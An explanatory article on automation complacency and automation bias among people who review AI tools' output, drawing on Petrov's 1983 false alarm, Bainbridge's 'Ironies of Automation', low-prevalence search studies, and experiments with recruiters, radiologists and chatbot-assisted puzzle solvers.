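# Automation complacency and the sniff test: keeping enough understanding to catch errors from AI tools

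## What are automation complacency and the sniff test?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, usually because the system has been reliable. By the early 1980s, engineers and psychologists were writing about the problem in relation to autopilots and computer-run industrial plants. It now concerns anyone whose job includes reviewing an AI tool's writing, code or diagnoses. Reviewers seldom have time to redo the work, so they often rely on a sniff test, a quick check of whether an output is plausible, based on general knowledge of the subject. A famous example comes from the Cold War, though the popular account oversimplifies what happened.

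### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could give the leadership perhaps 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads. The Soviets had that year added satellites that watched the American missile fields for launches, which extended the warning to about 30 minutes. Petrov's centre had to validate the satellites' reports. That night they reported one launch, then more, five in all. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". He rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and no missiles came. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds over a base in Montana had reflected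 sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor, at an angle possible only near the equinox.

Petrov's main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was the number of missiles. A country that starts a nuclear war has to cripple its enemy before the enemy can retaliate, and five missiles would have left most of the Soviet arsenal in place. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds.

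Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alert. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He knew it well because he had helped design and install it, according to Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed every check. He told the BBC that there were 28 or 29 of them, and he was not sure that a detection could pass them all under those circumstances. Finally, the ground radars showed nothing. He considered radar more reliable, but it detects a missile only well after launch, so an empty screen in the first few minutes was weak evidence that there was no attack.

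None of this made him certain. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). His accounts of his own thinking also disagree, so nobody can now establish how much the number five influenced him. He told Shuster that he did not want to be the one responsible for a third world war. In the Associated Press interview, given the same year, he said he had no time for such thoughts and was only deciding how far to believe the computer. In GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he attributes the decision more to gut feeling than to logic.

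Specialists also dispute how much Petrov's decision mattered. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 reconstruction, told Korducki that alerts went up the chain automatically, that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch, and that nobody would have fired on that information. "The man who saved the world" is therefore probably too grand a title, but his decision is still a clear example of a person judging a machine's output that he could not reproduce.

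Petrov could not look at Montana for himself, but he could compare the report with what a real attack should look like. That comparison was the sniff test. It relied on the fundamentals of a field, meaning the few principles, quantities and cause-and-effect relations from which a person can tell roughly what a right answer looks like. Here, they were one rough quantity (hundreds of missiles) and the reason behind it (a first strike has to disarm the other side). He did not need to understand how clouds reflect infrared light. Looking at the radar was a different kind of check, against a second instrument. His distrust of the new satellites was a judgement about the tool and would have counted just as much against a true alarm, whereas a sniff test applies to the output itself. A sniff test can also miss an error. If the same fault had produced three hundred false launches, the report would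 have matched his expectations.

### The vocabulary of relying on machines

Petrov knew it would have been easier to pass the alert up to his superiors. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticized him for doing so. Researchers have several names for taking that easier course, and for what leads people to take it.

Complacency, as defined above, depends on the error rate and the stakes, so checking less is not always a fault. Reading one in twenty of a tool's routine meeting summaries may be sensible. But an accountant who checked every line of an AI tool's reconciliations in January and looks only at the totals by June has become complacent if the tool still gets a line wrong most weeks.

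Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. For example, an insurance clerk might reject a claim because the AI summary lists no receipt, even though the receipt is on the desk. Unlike the accountant, who did not look, the clerk looked but deferred to the tool. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses "automation bias" for both kinds of over-reliance, and a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. The distinction is still useful because extra time for checking might help the accountant but would do little for the clerk.

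One serious case involved ordinary accounting software. Kahn and her co-authors recount how the UK Post Office's faulty system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for embezzlement. People who relied on the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. This meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud, which is the kind of conclusion a sniff test should catch.

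Relying too much on a tool leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a lawyer approves a contract with no cap on liability because the AI reviewer marked nothing. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a programmer accepts an AI-written fix that deletes the wrong records. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, he would have made a commission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which attributes both errors to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

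Other terms describe what happens to the person over months and years. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool, as when a consultant asks a chatbot to pick out what matters in a sixty-page report. People have long done this with calculators and notebooks, often without losing any ability they need. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years, writes none, and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Deskilling shows up in unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the tool.

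Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work from the start. A likely case is a junior programmer who has delivered working code for a year without ever tracking down a bug alone. The word comes from medicine, where, as *AI In Dental Education* explains, writers apply it to trainees and use "deskilling" for experienced clinicians. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* complicates that division by pointing out that expertise is uneven within one person's practice, so a doctor with thirty years' experience may meet a condition for which they never built up the relevant pattern of knowledge. The difference matters for checking AI output because a deskilled reviewer once knew what a right answer looked like and may be able to recover that knowledge with practice, while a never-skilled reviewer never had it. Early evidence suggests that never-skilling is a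 real danger. In a trial by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument that connects these terms is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what remains for the human operator to do once a computer runs the process. She wrote about chemical and power plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

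She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs physical skill and knowledge of the process, and Bainbridge argues that both decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. After years of only watching the automatic system, an experienced operator may be a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people easily retrieve what they use often. They also build this knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so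 classroom teaching has little lasting effect without practical exercises. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the situation is unusual, so they need more skill than average.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. (Petrov told GBH that his shifts lasted 12 hours.) Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge adds that operators will not closely watch automatic systems that have worked acceptably for a long time, a tendency known as automation complacency.

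The plant installed the computer because it decides faster and more accurately than the operator and takes more factors into account. No human can verify such decisions step by step as they happen, so the operator can only judge from a distance whether they seem acceptable, which is a sniff test. Bainbridge calls this task impossible and asks by what standard the operator should accept or reject the computer's decisions if human judgement was inadequate for making them.

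She also saw that the damage could stay hidden for a generation. Former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants, relying on skills that their successors would never have the chance to learn. Her last irony was therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that is impossible. She warned that making operators keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same can happen with weak forms of cognitive forcing, which is a step that makes people think before they accept an output, such as recording their own answer first. She also opposed artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert,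 since they would stop trusting the system. Seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real outputs to test whether the checker notices them, must avoid causing the same distrust.

Bainbridge's paper cites studies to support its argument but does not test its conclusion, and some of it applies to office work with AI better than the rest. Her operators had seconds or minutes to respond, while a lawyer can spend an afternoon on a draft contract, and she notes at the end that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. However, she also asked that automatic systems fail obviously, and language models do not, because a wrong paragraph reads as fluently as a right one. The link between practice and knowledge applies in any industry. If people come to understand a field by working in it, a tool that takes over the work also takes away their chances to learn how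 to check it.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Bainbridge's problem was once confined to control rooms and cockpits. In July 2026 the World Economic Forum article made much the same case about professional work in general, citing figures on how much AI tools have improved. SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix real faults in open-source software. The best system in 2023 fixed under 5% of them, while leading systems now fix well over 90% of those in a human-validated version of the test. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly and the leading model about 94%.

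Those scores measure what the tools can do, not how many hours people now spend reviewing work instead of doing it, but they do explain why work is shifting toward review. The article also cites Anthropic's usage data, in which AI use is concentrated in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work such as software development and technical writing, where checking an output takes expertise.

The time AI saves also adds pressure to cut back on checking its work. In an observational study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80%. At that rate, a ten-hour job takes two hours, and an hour of careful reading grows from a tenth of the job to half of it, which makes it the obvious place to save more time.

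The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Under the EU's data protection rules, a human review of an automated decision counts only if the reviewer has the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The World Economic Forum article observes that a regulation can give someone the power to intervene but cannot guarantee that the person can still tell when to use it. The article also asserts that in many cases today the person in the loop could no longer do the job without the AI, but it doesn't measure how many.

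## Why do people stop checking a tool that is usually right?

Bainbridge expected operators to grow complacent, but she did not test why. Researchers have since studied three possible causes: people divide their attention between tasks, they are bad at spotting rare events, and a check may be worth little to the person making it. Some critics respond that it is sensible to check a reliable machine less often, and that calling this complacency explains nothing.

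### Attention goes to the other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a computer flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

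After about 20 minutes, the people with the steady routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the people with the changing one. Some of the steady routines performed poorly throughout, so a good record may not be the whole cause. People may also see less reason to check a tool that has behaved the same way for long enough.

The experimenters also had people do only the monitoring. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the failures were visible enough, but people missed them when the tracking and the fuel also needed attention. Much office work is like the busier version. If a paralegal answers the phone and drafts letters while an AI tool sorts documents, neglecting the calls or letters causes visible problems, while the sorting seems to need no attention.

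Parasuraman later reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. That may be because each hour a tool works correctly gives people more evidence that it doesn't need supervision. They also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

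However, competing tasks cannot be the only cause. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Giving reviewers no other work should therefore help, but they will still miss some errors.

### Rare errors are harder to find

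People tend to miss things that seldom appear, even when looking for them is their only task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when the share of images containing a target (the prevalence) fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed (the miss rate) rose four-fold.

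Later studies found large effects too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

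One explanation is that people adapt to what they usually see. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms and correct detections both typically fall when targets are rare. This suggests that searchers demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they have found nothing. Both habits save time when there is rarely a target to find.

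If people miss targets because they answer too quickly, a chance to think again should help. The experiments in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) support this. People responded faster when targets were rare and missed many of them, but a good part of the misses were hasty responses that they could correct. Other attempts at a remedy have gone worse. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. (Seeded errors, which a later section covers, rely on a similar idea.)

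*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different cause. In the experiment, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. They also took longer to decide that nothing was there, which suggests they weren't rushing. But the researchers could not control when people's minds wandered, and some people may have reported mind wandering because they suspected they had just made a mistake. Haste and mind wandering may each explain some of the misses.

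None of these experiments used AI output. Searching a picture takes seconds, and the searcher knows what a T or a gun looks like, whereas someone reading an AI-drafted contract may not know what form a mistake will take. The percentages therefore do not apply to documents or code, but people checking an AI tool will probably also miss a larger share of its errors as the tool improves and errors become rarer.

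Fewer errors can still get through in total. Suppose the four-fold rise carried over to a tool whose error rate fell from 50% to 1%. The checker would miss four times the share of errors, but the tool would make only a fiftieth as many, so the number of missed errors would fall by 92%. People who depend on the work would be much safer, even though the checker would contribute less.

### What a check is worth

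Attention and rarity explain why people fail to notice errors, but people also decide not to look, and often they are right. A check is worth making only if

(chance of an error) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss if it gets through) > cost of the check.

Suppose an AI tool drafts reports for clients, a careful read catches 80% of errors, and an error that reaches the client takes 300 minutes to fix. If 5% of reports contain an error, reading each one saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 minutes. If the tool improves and only 1% contain an error, the same read saves 2.4 minutes. A five-minute read saves time overall only when the error rate is above about 2%, so a reviewer can reasonably stop doing it once the tool improves.

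The loss from an error matters as much as the error rate. If the report gave a drug dosage and an error did harm equivalent to losing 30,000 minutes, reading it would be worth four hours even at a 1% error rate.

All this assumes that the reviewer bears the whole loss from a missed error, but often someone else bears most of it. If the reviewer bears only a tenth, perhaps an awkward phone call and half an hour of corrections, the check is worth a tenth as much to the reviewer, though its total value to everyone is the same.

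| Reports with an error | Value of the check to everyone affected | Value to a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 1% | 2.4 minutes | 0.24 minutes (about 14 seconds) |

At a 5% error rate, a five-minute read saves the firm and its client a net seven minutes, but the reviewer loses almost four. A reviewer who thinks only of their own time will skip it. That counts as complacency, even though the reviewer may be alert and calculating correctly. In the Post Office case, the sub-postmasters went to court when others accepted the software's figures.

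The reviewer also has to estimate the error rate, and careless checking makes it look lower than it is. Suppose the true rate is 5%, but the reviewer only glances at each report and notices one error in five. If the reviewer never learns about the missed errors, the tool appears to be wrong 1% of the time. A careful read then seems to be worth 2.4 minutes when it is worth 12, so the reviewer sees even less reason to start reading carefully.

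The 80% catch rate also falls when errors become rare. If it drops to 40% at a 1% error rate, the check is worth 1.2 minutes, not 2.4. Rewards can offset some of this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets carried the same reward. But when the rarer targets carried higher rewards, prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Rewarding people for finding rare errors may therefore help, though they may still be worse at finding rare errors than common ones.

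### The recruiters who were told their AI was good

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, opens with a model of hiring that includes a similar calculation, then tests the model on professionals. In the model, a job candidate is either good or not, and a machine gives the recruiter a signal about which. The recruiter can decide on the signal alone or make an effort to learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and making the effort subtracts C, which is less than a half. The recruiter makes the effort only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, the recruiter looks into a candidate with a 70% chance of being good but accepts one with a 95% chance without checking.

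A more precise machine moves more candidates towards 0% or 100%, so the recruiter investigates fewer of them. The recruiter investigates everyone with a useless machine and nobody with a perfect one, and is always right in both cases. With any machine in between, the recruiter accepts some wrong signals. The combined accuracy of person and machine therefore falls at first as the machine improves, then rises.

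That result depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. If effort only improved the recruiter's judgement, he writes, accuracy would still dip, but the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped.

He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had to judge 44 applications for a software engineering job solely on the candidates' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The other groups received AI recommendations that were right every time, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, depending on the group. Their instructions described how good the AI was, and they could try it on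 eight practice applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

The recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application and opened more of it than any other group, including the group with no AI. Those with the 85% tool spent much less time and followed its advice more often. We would expect this, because checking takes effort and a better tool leaves the recruiter less to gain from it.

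The paper is better known for its other finding, that recruiters with the worse tool made better decisions. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong, because the two groups differed significantly on only one of Dell'Acqua's two measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly in whether they made the right choice, but they did on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident they were.

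Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from his reading of Dell'Acqua's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the worse tool and 74.4% with the better one. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Mollick's claim is mistaken, because Dell'Acqua found that AI of every quality improved decisions on average.

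By Collins's percentages, the better tool was right about 85% of the time, so a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored about ten points higher than the group did. These recruiters lost accuracy by overruling good advice, which is also evidence against the idea that they had stopped paying attention. The more experienced recruiters did worse than their juniors with the 85% tool but better with the 75% tool. The group with the better tool had no way to tell which recommendations to overrule, and more effort might not have helped, since a CV is a poor guide to how someone would do in a maths test.

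Collins also objects to the instructions, which said that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have reacted to those words rather than the accuracy figures. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. That seems fair. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put less work into checking a tool they believe to be better, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse.

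### Trusting the tool over the evidence

Someone may follow a tool even after seeing evidence that it is wrong, as the insurance clerk did with the receipt on the desk. Saving effort cannot explain this. Jovchevski and colleagues call it strong automation bias and regard it as deference, in which a person treats the tool as a higher authority than their own judgement. What they call weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at the evidence, is close to complacency and plausibly negligence.

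Psychologists have explained automation bias in two ways: people may be "cognitive misers" who accept the tool's answer to avoid the work of looking, or they may overestimate the tool. Experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, summarized by Jovchevski and colleagues, suggest that each explanation fits a different situation. When the contrary information was in plain view, people who believed computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. When they would have had to look for it, that belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more.

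A reviewer whose AI tool cites a document in another system is in the second situation. A link that opens the right page may help more than a warning about overtrust.

### Is complacency a real thing?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that other researchers were calling people complacent without working out how often they should have checked. Someone with several instruments to watch has to look at them in turn, and the best strategy can be to check a reliable one only rarely. Even a person who follows that strategy will sometimes miss a failure that happens between checks, so a missed failure does not show that anybody was complacent. The objection applies to the 1993 experiment, since its participants may have been right to give most of their attention to the tracking and the fuel.

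In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the matter by scoring each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task to find the best strategy. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, which supports the complacency explanation. But they became more efficient over time, whereas if a good record had been making them complacent, they should have got worse as the record grew longer. Their inefficient monitoring wasn't a sensible response to reliability either, because the best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. They may still have been learning the task.

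Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, using complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for science. They argued that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that it cannot be proved wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. The first two problems are easy to see when accident investigators say a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, but their only evidence of complacency is that he missed the warning. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to infer less about states of mind and to describe what people do.

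Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extended this criticism to the whole field of human factors. They argue that the field treats people as unreliable components, when most systems work only because people adapt to things the designers did not foresee. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after software forced the nose down. Neither the pilots nor the airlines knew that the software existed, and the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training. Saying that these crews failed to monitor the automation would be true in a sense, but it would not explain the crashes.

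Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the 2004 paper and to an earlier one by Dekker and David Woods. They defended the related concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support each concept, that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that each is distinct from performance. The last point matters most because it removes the circularity. If a researcher can measure a pilot's trust before anything goes wrong, then "he trusted it too much" is a claim that can be tested and found false.

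The reply answers the charge that such concepts can never be tested, but complacency is not one of the three it defends. Complacency is also harder to measure than trust. Researchers can measure trust in a tool with a questionnaire, but to measure complacency, as defined here, they also need a standard for how much checking would have been enough. Dekker and Hollnagel are therefore right about the way people often use the word after an accident. They are less persuasive about the experiments. People with steady automation and other work to do noticed fewer of its failures, and that finding does not depend on the word "complacency".

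To tell complacency from sensible trust, researchers need to compare how much people checked with how much checking the error rate and the stakes justified. They can measure how much people checked from eye movements, clicks or time spent. In the client report example, skipping the five-minute read is sensible when 1% of reports contain an error, even if an error gets through. If the rate rises to 5% and the reviewer had a fair chance to find out, skipping the read is complacent, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

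Changing the conditions would be a stronger test. Someone whose trust is sensible should check more when the tool gets worse or the loss from an error gets bigger, while someone who is complacent will check about as much as before. Dell'Acqua's recruiters adjusted their effort to what he told them about the tool, so by that measure they look more sensible than complacent. The experimenter could also change who bears the loss. If reviewers check more once they bear it themselves, the problem was their incentives, and telling them to be vigilant would not have helped.

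Eye tracking can show whether someone who missed a target never looked at it or looked at it without recognizing it. Dewis and colleagues report that when targets are rare, searchers often never look directly at them, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss them than if targets were common. Someone who looked directly at an error and dismissed it may still have done all the checking we could expect of them.

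## How often do people miss AI errors, and does expertise protect them?

In experiments, people miss anywhere from under a tenth to about four fifths of AI errors. The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. Some report the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, while others report the share of all decisions that the AI led people to get wrong, which is always smaller. The results also depend on the kind of error and how the tool presents its answer. Knowing the subject usually helps people catch errors, though specialists still accept many wrong answers. There is much less evidence that knowing about AI helps.

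### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents. Checking an answer like this takes seconds, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

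In the first of three main experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those it was set to answer wrongly. These figures include the many puzzles for which they never opened the chatbot.

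When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong anyway, and the chatbot gave the most tempting wrong answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they solved about 51% of the puzzles, roughly five points more than people working alone, so their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. People who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

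In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people with neither pay nor feedback. Shaw and Nave combined pay and feedback, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. The feedback may have mattered a great deal, since it gave people a chance to discover how unreliable the chatbot was, which most people who use AI at work do not find out so quickly.

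Pay and feedback also made people better at the puzzles in general, which complicates the result:

| Puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

People with pay and feedback were more selective about the chatbot's answers, but its errors still cost them at least as much, because they had more correct answers to lose. (The figures without the chatbot are less certain, since each person did only one such puzzle.)

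### Errors that more effort does not catch

The puzzles needed little knowledge, but knowledge mattered more in a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, such as a firm's direct greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. They had written the AI's answers themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Each worker checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven came with a wrong answer.

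Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions figures count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also made them reject good answers. Only 21% recognized that the AI was right about one table, a judgment that required knowing two ways of accounting for the emissions from purchased electricity.

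A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI was right or wrong on all of the first three tables. Pay and feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's study, perhaps because many people can solve a reasoning puzzle if they think harder, but they can't apply an accounting rule they don't know. The bonus may also have been too weak an incentive, since nine in ten workers would not win it.

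In another result, highlighted by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, workers corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had to type in the right figure themselves. Those workers also rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work made people less willing to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI, so they could not measure how many mistakes the AI's answers caused.

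### Does knowing the subject help?

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

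A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans, looking for bulges in the arteries. Here the AI's error was a false alarm, and the researchers recorded how often readers still rated the scan as unremarkable. Both experiments divided readers by experience:

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI alarm |
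|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI's mammography advice was right, beginners did almost as well as very experienced radiologists (more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society). When it was wrong, the very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the beginners, a gap of about 26 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would therefore see little reason to prefer an expert checker. But even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

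The mammography figures compare readings made with correct and incorrect AI advice, so part of the drop may only reflect the loss of a correct suggestion. The brain scan experiment allows a better comparison because its readers also saw the scans without AI. False alarms had no effect on its very experienced readers, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much lower rate among 28 pathology staff, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI tool. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 readings, or 7%, a participant who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing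 a wrong AI estimate. In another 29 readings, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. The paper cites earlier medical studies in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 6% to 11% of the time.

The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so it can't be compared with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, which covers only the wrong answers that people saw. More experienced staff also moved less towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the average was about 0.5, and people with more than 15 years of experience scored roughly 0.2 lower than those with under five. These scores cover good advice as well as bad, so they are only indirect evidence that experience prevented errors.

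Time pressure did not make wrong advice more persuasive in either study. The pathology staff switched to a wrong answer equally often with and without a ten-second countdown, though their errors were larger under the countdown. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle adopted 72% of the wrong answers they saw, while people with unlimited time adopted 75%.

These were mostly commission errors, whereas an eye-tracking study tested omission errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI. The readers were professionals doing a version of their own job, but the study was small and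 the researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

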